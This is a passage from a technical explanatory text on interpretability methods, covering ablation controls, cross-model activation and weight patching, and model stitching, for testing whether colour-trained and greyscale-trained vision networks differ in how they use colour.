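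Early greyscale training may contribute much less to the preference for shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that imitated the development of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision, in all seven combinations of the three. They measured shape bias, the share of answers that matched the shape among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 0.34 after ordinary training, 0.41 when only sharpness developed, 0.44 when sharpness and colour developed, and 0.73 when only contrast sensitivity developed.

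Adding colour development to sharpness therefore raised shape bias by 0.03. Lu and colleagues trained one network per combination, so a difference this small could be due to chance. All the networks, including the one with ordinary training, also received some randomly chosen greyscale and blurred images, which may have reduced the measured effect of colour development. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that missing colour caused most of the shape preference in the biomimetic network.

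### Removing shape along with colour

Even with a perfectly matched pair of models, ablating a unit removes everything it encodes. Subtracting the loss on greyscale images corrects for this only if the unit's other functions are the same on both kinds of image. A unit that responds to red, round objects may be inactive on all greyscale images. Removing it then causes no loss on greyscale images, so the whole loss on colour images counts towards E as an effect of colour, even if the network was using the unit to detect roundness.

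The control is to remove units with similar shape tuning but little colour sensitivity. If this lowers accuracy on colour images as much as removing the colour-tuned units does, the drop from removing the colour-tuned units was probably due to lost shape information.

In the first layer, an experimenter can also remove a filter's colour sensitivity and keep its response to brightness. Let s be the sum of a filter's red, green and blue weights at one pixel. Replacing the three weights with 0.299s, 0.587s and 0.114s makes the filter respond to a colour image exactly as it previously responded to the greyscale copy. For example, a single-pixel filter with weights of 2, −1 and 0 gives 340 for the reddish pixel (200, 60, 50). With the new weights, it gives about 101, the pixel's luma. Both sets of weights give 100 for a grey pixel of brightness 100.

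In deeper layers, the experimenter can replace a unit's activations on the colour image with its activations on the greyscale copy. This keeps any response to shape that doesn't depend on colour. It would still silence the unit that responds to red, round objects, so the comparison with shape-matched units is still needed.

### Activation size

Removing a unit with large activations disturbs the later layers more, whatever the unit encodes. For a grey pixel with a value of 100 in each colour channel, a filter with three weights of 1 gives 300, while one with weights of 1, −1 and 0 gives 0. Many parts of ordinary photographs are dull in colour, so less colour-sensitive filters may well have larger activations on average. This could partly explain why removing the least colour-sensitive filters did so much damage in the biomimetic network.

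The colour score that Vogelsang and colleagues used also depends on the size of the weights. Doubling all of a filter's weights doubles its score, although the filter's relative preference for colour over brightness stays the same. A filter with large weights and a slight preference for colour can therefore rank above a filter with small weights that responds only to colour. Their score for spatial frequency doesn't have this problem, because it divides by the total strength of the filter.

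To control for activation size, an experimenter can match each colour-sensitive unit with another, randomly chosen unit from the same layer whose activations on the colour images have about the same average and spread. The experimenter then removes the matched units instead, and repeats the random choice many times to get a range of losses for comparison. If E is 22 points for the colour-sensitive units and between −3 and 5 for nearly all the random sets, activation size alone does not explain the effect. Vogelsang and colleagues compared the two ends of their ranking, which cannot rule out activation size as the explanation.

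Replacing activations with their average instead of zero also helps. If a unit's activation only varies between 290 and 310, it carries little information about the image, but setting it to zero changes the input to the next layer by about 300. Setting it to 300 removes the same information and changes that input by at most 10.

### Compensation by other units

Other units may compensate for the ones removed. Lietzow and colleagues, for example, saw the effect of the attention heads mostly when they ablated the heads together. If every colour-sensitive unit has a near-duplicate, removing half of them may have no effect, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use colour.

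Removing units in growing numbers only partly solves the problem of other units substituting for the removed ones. The experimenter can also remove each unit together with the units whose responses to the test colours are most similar to its own, since these are its most likely substitutes. The control is to remove random groups of the same size and activation strength, because any network will fail if it loses enough units.

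Both models should be tested with random units removed as a control, since one may have more spare units than the other. Suppose that removing 20 random units lowers accuracy on colour images by 4 points in the colour-trained model and by 12 in the greyscale-trained one. If removing the 20 most colour-sensitive units lowered accuracy by 15 points in each model, that loss would be well above the loss from random removal in the first model but close to it in the second.

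The two models may also differ in how many colour-sensitive units they have. The biomimetic network's filters had lower colour scores overall, so its most colour-sensitive quarter was probably less colour-sensitive than the standard network's. For this reason alone, removing that quarter could impair the network's use of colour less. An experimenter can check this by running the comparison twice, first removing equal numbers of units from both models, and then removing every unit above a fixed level of colour sensitivity. Each run would also include removing random groups of the same size for comparison.

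## Moving activations from one trained model into another

Ablation takes a component's information away, but it cannot show what the same component would have contributed after different training. With paired models, the experimenter can copy a component's activation from the colour-trained model into the greyscale-trained one and see whether the second model starts to answer like the first. In this method, cross-model activation patching, the donor is the model that supplies the activation and the receiver is the model that gets it. The experimenter takes four steps for each component k:

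1. Run the donor on an image, saving the activation of k and recording the output.
2. Run the receiver on the same image and record its output.
3. Run the receiver on that image again, overwrite k with the donor's activation and let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Swap the roles of donor and receiver and repeat.

The score has the same form as the restoration score, with the donor's output in place of the clean one and the receiver's in place of the corrupted one:

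S = (M_patched − M_receiver) / (M_donor − M_receiver)

The score is unusable where the two models already agree, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Patching an activation from the colour-trained model into the greyscale-trained model tests whether the activation is sufficient, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, as when patching within a single model.

Replacing a layer's whole output with another model's is informative, unlike the same replacement within a single model, because the receiving model's later layers may be unable to use the donor's activations. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped hidden states one layer at a time between a base language model and a version tuned on human preferences.

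### Llama-7B and its arithmetic-trained versions

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for language models in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They wanted to know why fine-tuning (further training) on arithmetic had improved a seemingly unrelated skill. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on) and ended with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of them correctly. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, each completed 82% correctly.

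The researchers first looked for the attention heads that do this task in Llama. They replaced the signals between heads with signals from prompts about other boxes and objects, and kept the heads where this hurt performance most. Dropping heads that contributed little left a circuit of 72 heads. When they set all other heads to their average activations, the circuit still scored 66%, while random sets of the same size scored about 0%. The same 72 heads scored 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, so they account for most of the fine-tuned models' performance.

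The circuit has four groups that work roughly in sequence. Structure readers collect information about each part of the list, position detectors find where the list mentions the box in question, and position transmitters move that position to the last token. Value fetchers then use the position to look up the object and pass its name to the output.

Prakash and colleagues patched one group at a time from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, a score of about 1. Patching the position transmitters also improved it substantially. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism that Llama already had.

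The researchers patched only into Llama, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fine-tuned models depend on these heads. The patched heads also came from larger circuits of 175 heads, identified separately in Goat and FLoat, so the original 72 may not account for the whole gain. The value fetchers are at the end of the sequence, so their activations reflect any improvement in the heads before them. The patch would have worked just as well even if fine-tuning had left the value fetchers' own weights unchanged.

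### Where a difference is produced and where it is carried

A two-layer network shows the problem. Let c be the redness of an apple. The first layer computes a = w₁c, and the second computes the output, b = w₂a. In both models w₂ is 1, but w₁ is 1 in the colour-trained model and 0 in the grey-trained model. For a red apple with c = 1, the colour-trained model outputs 1 and the grey-trained model outputs 0.

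Copying either a or b from the colour-trained model into the grey-trained one raises the output to 1, so both layers have a score of 1. But the models differ only in w₁, so the second layer just passes on a difference that the first layer produces.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by copying a component's weights instead of its activation, and calculates the score in the same way. In the example, copying w₁ gives a score of 1, while copying w₂ gives 0 because the two models have the same w₂.

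Sun and colleagues applied both kinds of patch to pairs of base and instruction-tuned language models, with tasks such as answering in capital letters. A long answer has no single correct token to score, so they measured the model's hidden state instead. For each instruction, they averaged the difference it made to the tuned model's hidden state to get a direction. They then measured how closely a patched model's state matched that direction. The direction was reliable for only six of the tasks they considered.

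For the capital-letters task, the highest activation scores were mostly for attention heads in the middle layers and nearby units, while the highest weight scores were mainly for units in the early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads in the tuned model sharply reduced its performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early units recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early units produce the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on.

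To check this, they traced which units supplied the 20 highest-scoring heads. In the smallest model, weight patching had also selected about 35% of the units traced from an average head and 54% of those traced from the best-matching head. Some of this overlap may arise because both methods use the weight differences between the two models.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a different task and found a similar separation between the weights that caused a change and the activations that carried it. Fine-tuning on example dialogues changed how two language models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version directly to the upper layers of the other and found that the weights responsible were in the early layers. Activation patches from the middle layers onwards transferred the change only through the tokens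 after the text, where the model processes the question and forms its answer.

Weight patching could also miss a change that training made in two layers at once, if the experimenter tests weights one component at a time. Suppose both weights are 0 in the grey-trained model. Copying either weight alone leaves the output at 0, because the signal passes through both weights and the other is still 0. The output becomes 1 only when both are copied together.

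Testing every unit can also be slow. In the smallest of Sun and colleagues' three main models, it took about 25 hours per task. A gradient-based estimate took six seconds and found 80% of the same top 1,000 units in that model, but only about half in the two larger ones. An image classifier with a few thousand channels is small enough to test each channel directly instead of using an estimate.

### Comparing a foreign activation with the model's own

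The score S depends on the two models giving different outputs. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed a version for models that behave alike, because they suspected that instruction tuning hardly changes social bias. They measured how much more probable a stereotyped sentence is under a model, such as one that calls Italians lazy, than the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They then added random noise to the model's representation of the word "Italy", which reduced this gap, and restored one hidden state at a time.

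Cross-model patching works like ordinary patching, except that the restored state comes from the other model's clean run instead of the same model's. The restoration score, N, is calculated as before, with all three outputs taken from the receiving model, so the scores for the other model's activation and the receiver's own can be compared directly. If each state restores 70% of the preference, the two are interchangeable for this purpose.

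Yahia and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models on three kinds of bias, patching in both directions. When they restored the state of the demographic word at the first layer, the cross-model and within-model scores differed by at most 0.024. Agreement at this layer is a weak test, because the state is so close to the input that it probably does little more than identify the word. The scores were also similar in later layers, where agreement is more informative.

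For colour, the corrupted input would be a grey copy of the image. The experimenter would run the colour-trained model on the grey copy, patch in the grey-trained model's activation for the colour original, and check whether this restores as much performance as patching in the colour-trained model's own activation. If it does, the grey-trained model also encodes the relevant colour information at that point. The reverse test, which patches the colour-trained model's activation into the grey-trained model, is less useful. In the earlier invented example, the grey-trained model scored 80% on colour images and 84% on grey ones, so the denominator would be −4 points and an improvement would give a negative score. Yahia and colleagues did not calculate N across training checkpoints when the gap was too small for a reliable ratio.

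### Why the models need a common parent

Copying a component from one model to the same place in another makes sense only if the component does a similar job in both. Suppose two networks classify apples by computing 2 × redness + size. In network A, unit 1 responds to redness and unit 2 to size. In network B, the units are swapped, and so are their outgoing weights. The two networks classify every image identically.

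For a small red apple with redness 1 and size 0, A's units have the values (1, 0), B's have the values (0, 1), and both networks output 2. Copying unit 1 from A into B gives B the values (1, 1), which represent an apple that is both large and red, so B's output rises to 3. Copying unit 2 instead gives (0, 0) and an output of 0. Both patches have large effects even though there is no difference between the networks to find.

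When larger networks are trained from different random weights, unit 17 in one may not correspond to unit 17 in another, or to any single unit. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan F. (2026) compared nine small language models that differed only in their random seeds, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features and rebuild them from those features. At every internal layer from the second block onwards, an autoencoder fitted to one model's activations rebuilt the other models' activations less accurately than predicting their average would have.

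### Matching by permutation or rotation

Experimenters can try to match the units before patching. To match by permutation, they show both networks the same images, correlate every unit in one with every unit in the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. In the example, this pairs A's redness unit with B's, so the patch correctly changes nothing.

To match by rotation, they look for a way of turning one network's whole set of activations to fit the other's. If the rows of X_A and X_B are the two networks' activations for the same images, they find the matrix Q that minimises

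‖X_B Q − X_A‖, with QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q preserves all distances and angles. Each matched unit can then be a mixture of many original ones.

A rotation suits the hidden states of a transformer because the layers that read and write those states can absorb it without changing the model's output. Permutation is the natural choice for a convolutional network, because each unit sets its own negative totals to zero, and mixing units before this step gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about Jordan F.'s experiments with language models, reports that the best rotation was far from a permutation.

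After rotation, the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variation in the other models' activations. Random noise with matching averages and correlations scored 94–98% on the same test, so the result shows that rotation restores the overall shape of the activations, but it is weaker evidence that individual features line up.

Matching also assumes that each component has a counterpart, which may not be true for colour. If the colour-trained network has a colour unit and the grey-trained one does not, a one-to-one pairing will still give the colour unit a partner, perhaps one that responds to brightness. The result also depends on the images used for matching. The filter with weights of 1, −1 and 0 always gives 0 on grey images, so it has no correlation with any other unit. But on colour images, the procedure could pair it with a unit that happens to respond to red objects, which would hide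 part of the difference the experimenter wants to measure.

Fine-tuning both models from a common parent avoids most of this. The two models start with the same units in the same places, and moderate further training usually changes the weights only slightly. Yahia and colleagues measured the similarity of corresponding weights on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The median for each of their three pairs of models was between 0.987 and 0.9999.

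In one of those pairs, the released base version of the language model OLMo 2 1B had a similarity of almost exactly 0 to the instruction-tuned version, because the developers had started the tuning from a different checkpoint. Yahia and colleagues found that checkpoint among the saved ones and used it instead.

Long training can also make related models incompatible. When Jordan F. compared an early and a final checkpoint from a single training run, the autoencoder failed on the early one almost as badly as it did on unrelated models. The comparison covered only one layer of one model, and Jordan F. calls it the most dubious part of the experiment, but it is a reason to check compatibility instead of assuming it. Laubrock checked it by comparing how the two versions arranged their activations for the same inputs, and by testing the combined models on a task that both versions handled equally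 well.

### How the test would run for colour

No published study appears to have patched activations between a colour-trained and a greyscale-trained vision model. The closest experiments, such as those of Lietzow and colleagues, patched activations between runs of a single model. But the language-model studies provide enough information to describe what such an experiment would involve.

The experimenter trains a parent model on greyscale photographs, copying the grey value into all three channels, and then continues training in two branches. One branch trains on new photographs of ripe and unripe apples in colour, and the other trains on the same photographs in grey. A parent trained on colour would be a poor choice because both branches would inherit its colour units, and training the second branch on grey images would do little to change them.

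Training should steadily shrink all weights so that the parent's random responses to colour fade. The network should not use batch normalisation, which made the grey-trained detectors of Wang and colleagues fail on colour images.

Each test item is a pair of images, one red and one green, of an apple that is in neither branch's training data. The two images have equal luma. Let g be the lead of "ripe" over "unripe" for the red image minus the same lead for the green image. For example, if the colour branch's lead is 4.0 for red and −4.0 for green, its g is 8. If the grey branch's lead is 0.2 for both, its g is 0.

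The experimenter patches each version of the apple separately, using the donor's activation for that version, and calculates S with g in place of M. If a patch from the colour branch changes the grey branch's lead to 2.2 for the red apple and −1.8 for the green apple, then g = 4 and S = 0.5.

Using g removes a likely source of error. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject shifts its activations in a consistent direction, even for unrelated text. A branch trained only on apples could have a similar shift. If a patch carried this shift but no information about colour, and raised both leads to 2.2, the score for the red apple alone would be (2.2 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2) ≈ 0.53, while the score using g would be 0.

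The experimenter patches activations between the colour and grey branches in both directions, and also copies each component's weights from the colour branch into the grey one. Different hypotheses about a component predict different scores, provided no other component performs the same function.

| Hypothesis about the component | Activation, colour to grey | Activation, grey to colour | Weights, colour to grey |
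|---|---|---|---|
| It produces colour information that both branches can use | High | High | High |
| It carries usable colour information from earlier layers | High | High | Near 0 |
| It encodes colour in a form that only the colour branch can use | Near 0 | High | Near 0 |
| It differs between the branches for reasons unrelated to colour | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The third hypothesis is a serious possibility for many components. In the two-layer example, the grey-trained model could use redness as soon as a patch supplied it, but only because it happened to have w₂ = 1. Training on grey images does not push later layers to learn such a weight. A failed patch from colour to grey is therefore poor evidence that a component does not encode colour, which makes the patch in the other direction important.

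Patching an activation from the grey branch into the colour branch can lower g because the activation lacks colour information, or because the two branches have diverged during training, making their activations incompatible. To distinguish these causes, the experimenter trains a second colour branch from the same parent as a control, with the photographs in a different order. The grey branch should use this second order too.

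The two colour branches have nearly the same g, so S can't be used for patches between them, and the experimenter compares the raw changes in g instead. Suppose an activation from the grey branch lowers g from 8 to 3, while one from the second colour branch lowers it only to 7.5. Most of the drop in g is then due to the difference between colour and grey training. If both patches lower g to 3, the components no longer correspond across branches, and the result gives no information about colour.

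*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes two other controls that would transfer easily. The experimenters patched the same attention heads from a prompt that followed the same rule with different words, and also patched an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The equivalents here are patching in an activation from a photograph of a different apple of the same colour, and patching randomly chosen components. If the activation from the different apple works as well as the original, the component probably carries colour rather than the details of one photograph. If patching random components works as well, the effect isn't specific to the component being tested.

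A further branch can show whether colour has to be useful during training. Laubrock's training study is a good template for it. Laubrock trained three versions of a language model in each of five conditions, all on the same 20,000 conversations. Four conditions added about 2,000 texts to judge. The labels were correct in the first, random in the second, and based on a misleading stereotype in the third, while the fourth used the same texts with an unrelated question. The fifth condition had no extra texts.

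The random labels in Laubrock's study correspond to a branch trained on randomly recoloured apples, where colour is present but does not predict ripeness. In that study, the labels changed the models' answers but had little effect on what probes could decode from the text itself. The apple branches could likewise have similar colour information in their early layers but use it differently in later ones. Patching activations between the colour and recoloured branches would test this.

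**Patching part of a layer.** The experimenter can also transfer only the directions in a layer's activations that seem to represent colour. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows why the result should be compared with patching other directions. The researchers expected a fine-tuned model's improvement to lie in a particular plane of its activations, but patching that plane into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching the few directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%.

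If the same happened with apples, the colour branch's advantage would come from something other than the colour directions the experimenter had identified. Patching the whole layer would have produced a good score and hidden this.

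## Joining colour and greyscale models with a trained layer

Unlike cross-model patching, model stitching doesn't need two models with a common parent, because the experimenter trains a small layer to translate one model's activations into a form the other can use. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. One model, the sender, supplies the early layers, and the other, the receiver, supplies the late ones. The experimenter takes four steps:

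1. Cut both trained models at the same layer and freeze all their weights.
2. Connect the sender's early layers to the receiver's late layers through a new layer, the stitch.
3. Train only the stitch, usually on labelled images, until the joined model's answers are as accurate as possible.
4. Compare the joined model's accuracy on new images with the receiver's own accuracy.

The stitching penalty is the difference between the receiver's accuracy alone and its accuracy with the sender's early layers. If a colour-trained receiver scores 90% alone and 85% with the early layers of a greyscale-trained sender, the penalty is 5 percentage points.

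The stitching layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the whole task. In convolutional networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which replaces the channels at each position with weighted sums of those channels. This can undo a reordering or rotation of the channels, but it cannot combine information from different parts of the image.

### What a successful join seemed to mean

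Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to test whether successful networks all learn roughly the same internal representations, and their results suggested that they do. Joining networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights gave penalties of at most 3 points, and joining networks trained on ImageNet with and without labels gave penalties of at most 5. A network trained only to tell animals from objects could supply the first half of the layers for a network that distinguishes all ten classes. Untrained senders gave high penalties, especially at late layers, so the stitch did not seem to be learning the task by itself.

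Bansal and colleagues inferred that networks with very different internal representations would fail to join. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that if two representations can serve similar purposes, "in some sense they encode similar information". By this reasoning, if the early layers of a greyscale-trained sender could replace those of a colour-trained receiver without loss of performance, colour training would have added nothing important to the receiver's early layers.

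However, Hernandez and colleagues also found a reason for doubt when they joined every ordered pair of 16 small ResNets at every combination of layers. Late layers of the sender could stand in for much earlier layers of the receiver, which was surprising because late layers should have lost much of the detail that early ones contain. Either the networks keep more detail than researchers had assumed, or the stitch produces activations that the receiver would never normally compute but that still lead to the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues call the second explanation the hacking hypothesis. They measured how far the stitched activations were from the normal ones, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

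### Four sets of coloured digits

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested the inference directly by joining models they had trained to rely on different information. They made four datasets from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using ten background colours.

| Dataset | Images | Correct answer | What a model can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | White digit on a colour that always goes with that digit | The digit | Colour, shape or both |
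| Digit | White digit on a randomly chosen colour | The digit | Shape |
| Colour | White digit on a randomly chosen colour | The colour | Colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain coloured square | The colour | Colour |

In the Correlated images, for example, every 0 has a red background and every 1 has a green one. A model trained on the Colour images has to give the same answer whichever digit is present, and the Colour-Only images contain no digits. The shade varies by about 10% from image to image, so a model cannot memorise ten colour values.

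The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and used the Digit model as the receiver. They trained and tested the stitch on Correlated images, where colour and shape both give the right answer. This setup imitates an ordinary dataset with a shortcut that the experimenter may not have noticed.

Every sender joined successfully at all five positions tested, and the joined models were more accurate than the Digit model alone. Joining the Colour-Only sender before the first block of layers raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. By the usual standard, then, a model that has learned only about colour is fully compatible with one that classifies by shape.

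Bansal and colleagues treat such an improvement as a sign that the sender has the better representation. Smith and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction, because each model's representation would then be better than the other's. The Colour-Only model scores 68.6% on Correlated images by itself, probably because the white digits interfere with it, and 98.5% with the Digit model as its sender. Joining the Digit model to itself also raises its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitch does more than align two representations.

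Smith and colleagues also trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares. This ruled out the possibility that these results arose because the stitch was passing traces of the digit's outline from the colour sender to the receiver when the sender processed Correlated images. The receiver in this test was a model trained on greyscale digits, with the grey value copied into all three channels.

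The joined model classified the ten colours with 100% accuracy at every position, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on digits. This difference means little, because plain colours are easier to tell apart than handwritten digits. The more important result is that the late layers of a greyscale-trained model worked as part of a colour classifier, with the output that used to mean 0 now meaning red.

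An untrained sender also gave 100% in this test, and so did the greyscale-trained model when joined to itself. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that probes can decode colour from networks with random weights. An untrained sender is therefore a useful comparison in a colour test, but it won't necessarily fail.

Restricting the stitch further does not help much either. Smith and colleagues penalised the size of the stitch's weights and joined a model trained on background colour to one trained on digits. With a mild penalty, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy at some positions, but they also prevented the colour model from joining properly to itself.

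### Noise, photographs and birdsong

Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender with random noise. They picked ten random points in the space of the Digit receiver's input activations, one per class, and generated 6,000 training examples around each point by adding noise. The stitch joined this clustered noise to the receiver without loss, although the noise did not come from images and so contained no information about colour or shape.

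The results were similar with ResNet-50 and more realistic tasks. The table gives the joined models' accuracy on the sender's inputs at three of the six positions. The last column is the receiver's own accuracy, which the joined model has to match.

| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the final classifier | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into stylised ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
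| Stylised ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |

The stylised model relies more on shape than the ImageNet model does, yet the ImageNet sender joined it successfully from the third block onwards. The birdsong model identifies ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Its final classifier sorted photographs into ten ImageNet classes more accurately than the full model sorts birdsong.

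The birdsong result is less surprising than it sounds, because at the last position the receiver contributes only one fixed weighted sum per class. This makes the joined model little more than a linear probe on the ImageNet sender. The noise result is stronger evidence, because the noise passed through several blocks of the receiver and the joined model still assigned it to the correct class, out of 1,000, 96.6% of the time.

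A failed join is also hard to interpret. The stylised sender reached only 49.2% with the ImageNet receiver, but the stylised model itself scores just 56.2% on stylised images, so the sender may not separate the classes well enough. Training may instead have missed a suitable stitch. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined the early layers of DINOv2 to the late layers of another vision model, SigLIP 2. With the join at layer 2, accuracy was 25.1% when they trained the stitch only on class labels, and 51.7% when they first trained it to reproduce the receiver's final activations and then trained it on the labels.

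### Why unrelated models can join

A stitch trained on labels needs only to move the sender's clusters of activations to places that the receiver already classifies correctly. An example with two classes and two units shows how little this requires.

Suppose the receiver has learned to tell 0 from 1 by shape. At the layer where the experimenter cuts it, zeros produce activations near (3, 0) and ones produce activations near (0, 3). Its late layers answer "0" if the first number is larger. The sender has learned about colour, and produces activations near (2, 1) for red squares and (1, 1) for green ones. If the experimenter labels red squares "0" and green squares "1", training could find this stitch:

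T(a, b) = (3a − 3b, −3a + 6b)

The stitching layer sends (2, 1) to (3, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 3), so the joined model gives the intended answer for both colours. The layer does this only by moving two clusters, even though red has nothing in common with the shape of a zero.

Swapping the two outputs of the stitch would send red to (0, 3), and the joined model would answer "1" for red just as reliably. Smith and colleagues similarly joined a greyscale-trained digit model to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 0 counted as a 1. The joins succeeded at the later layers and lost some accuracy at the earlier ones, even though each digit now had to produce a different digit's activations.

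The clusters have to be well separated. In the two-unit example, the joined model outputs "0" when 6a − 9b is positive. This value is 3 for a typical red square at (2, 1) but −0.3 for an unusual one at (1.6, 1.1), so the model gets the unusual one wrong. When Smith and colleagues doubled the spread of their noise clusters, the accuracy of a receiver trained on greyscale digits fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The receiver scored about 98% on real digits, so they could make noise score higher or lower than a real representation just by adjusting its spread.

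With ten classes, a linear map can likewise send the ten cluster centres to any ten targets, as long as no centre is a weighted sum of the others. A 1×1 convolution is more restricted because it applies the same weights at every position, but it was usually flexible enough in these experiments.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a more general account. Let Z_S and Z_R be the sender's and receiver's activations at the join, and Y the correct label. If the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of Z_R and there is no limit on the complexity of the stitch, a perfect join is possible exactly when

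I(Z_R; Y | Z_S) = 0

This means that someone who already knows the sender's activation would learn nothing more about the label from the receiver's. In the Correlated images, colour alone determines the label, so the condition holds for a sender that encodes only colour. This condition is much weaker than requiring the sender and receiver to contain the same information about the image itself.

Almudévar and Ortega recommend joining the models in both directions, because one may contain information about the label that the other lacks. This is sensible, but it would not have exposed the difference between colour and shape here, because shape alone also determines the label in the Correlated images and so the condition holds in the other direction too.

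### Fitting the stitch without labels

An experimenter can instead fit the stitch without using class labels. In direct matching, the aim is to reproduce the activation that the receiver itself computes for the same image. If f(x) is the sender's activation for image x and r(x) is the receiver's, the experimenter chooses the stitch T that minimises the average of

‖T(f(x)) − r(x)‖

Suppose the digit receiver in the two-unit example responds to a plain square of any colour with about (1, 1). Direct matching then maps both red and green to (1, 1). The joined model cannot distinguish them, so the false match disappears.

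Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two ways of fitting a stitch on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They first checked whether each method gave a layer a higher similarity score with itself than with any other layer in the same network. Direct matching did this for every layer, but fitting with labels did it for only 64% of ResNet layers and 24% of transformer layers.

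Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the methods could match corresponding layers in two separately trained networks. For the ResNets, direct matching succeeded in 66% of cases and fitting with labels in 35%. For the transformers, the rates were only 12% and 10%. The researchers attribute the failures of fitting with labels mainly to stitches that produce activations outside the receiving network's normal range, which is broadly consistent with the hacking hypothesis.

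In direct matching, a small error at the join can grow as it passes through the receiver's later layers. Functional latent alignment, which a group at Linköping University introduced in 2025, addresses this by also matching the receiver's activations at later layers, up to the last one before the classifier. The experimenter divides the error at each layer by the size of the receiver's normal activation there, then minimises the average of these relative errors. Like direct matching, this method requires no class labels.

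*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026), a later paper from the same group, shows that neither method solves the problem of models that rely on different cues. The researchers trained the sender, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added coloured pixel that indicated the class, and the receiver on ordinary photographs. The sender did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it must have relied on the pixel. When the researchers fitted and tested the stitch on photographs with the pixel, the two models appeared highly similar in the deep layers, whether the fitting used labels, direct matching or functional latent alignment.

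The two-unit example helps explain this. In Correlated images, every red background comes with a zero, so the receiver's activation is about (3, 0) for a red image and about (0, 3) for a green one. Direct matching therefore has the same targets as fitting with labels and produces the same stitch. If the backgrounds were random, half of the red images would show a one. The best match for either colour would then be the average, (1.5, 1.5), and a sender that encoded only colour could not be joined to the receiver. Even without labels, such a sender can still be joined if colour and shape are correlated in the images.

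### Invariance-aware stitching

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a further change that uses artificial images to show what the sender leaves out. For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until the sender's activation at the join is almost the same as for x. They then fit the stitch on these artificial images, using the receiver's own responses to them as targets, and test the joined model on normal images.

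Suppose x is a white zero on a red background and the sender encodes only colour. The artificial image has to be red enough to produce the same activation, but it doesn't have to contain a zero. The receiver, which classifies by shape, might respond to it with (1, 1) instead of (3, 0). In that case, the stitch learns to map red to (1, 1), and the joined model fails on real zeros. If the sender encoded shape, the artificial image would need similar shape information, and the receiver would be more likely to respond as it does to a zero.

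The researchers tested four senders with the same CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a network trained from different random weights, one first trained without labels, and the one trained on the coloured pixels. They measured how closely the joined model's predictions agreed with the receiver's. With the artificial images, agreement fell more sharply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and for the pixel-trained sender it soon dropped to chance. The method did not work when they fitted the stitch to class labels instead of the receiver's responses, because the labels stay the same even if the artificial image contains nothing the receiver would recognise.

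A second experiment showed that a stitch can use a cue that neither model has learned. The sender was trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10, both without coloured pixels. The researchers fitted the stitch on photographs with the pixels, then tested the joined model on photographs with either the correct pixels or pixels swapped between classes. All the ordinary ways of fitting the stitch produced joined models that relied on the pixels. Fitting it with the artificial images made this reliance much smaller, and often close to zero.

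The findings were broadly similar for VGG-16 and two vision transformers, but the artificial images were less faithful to the originals for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes than for those trained on CIFAR-10. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are. Agreement fell somewhat even between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so a colour test again needs two colour-trained models as a baseline.

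### Stitching in a colour test

To compare paired models this way, an experimenter should fit the stitch without class labels where possible, by matching the receiver's activations at the join and in later layers. Colour should vary independently of shape in the images used for fitting and testing. Artificial images generated for each sender provide a further safeguard, if the experimenter has the resources to make them.

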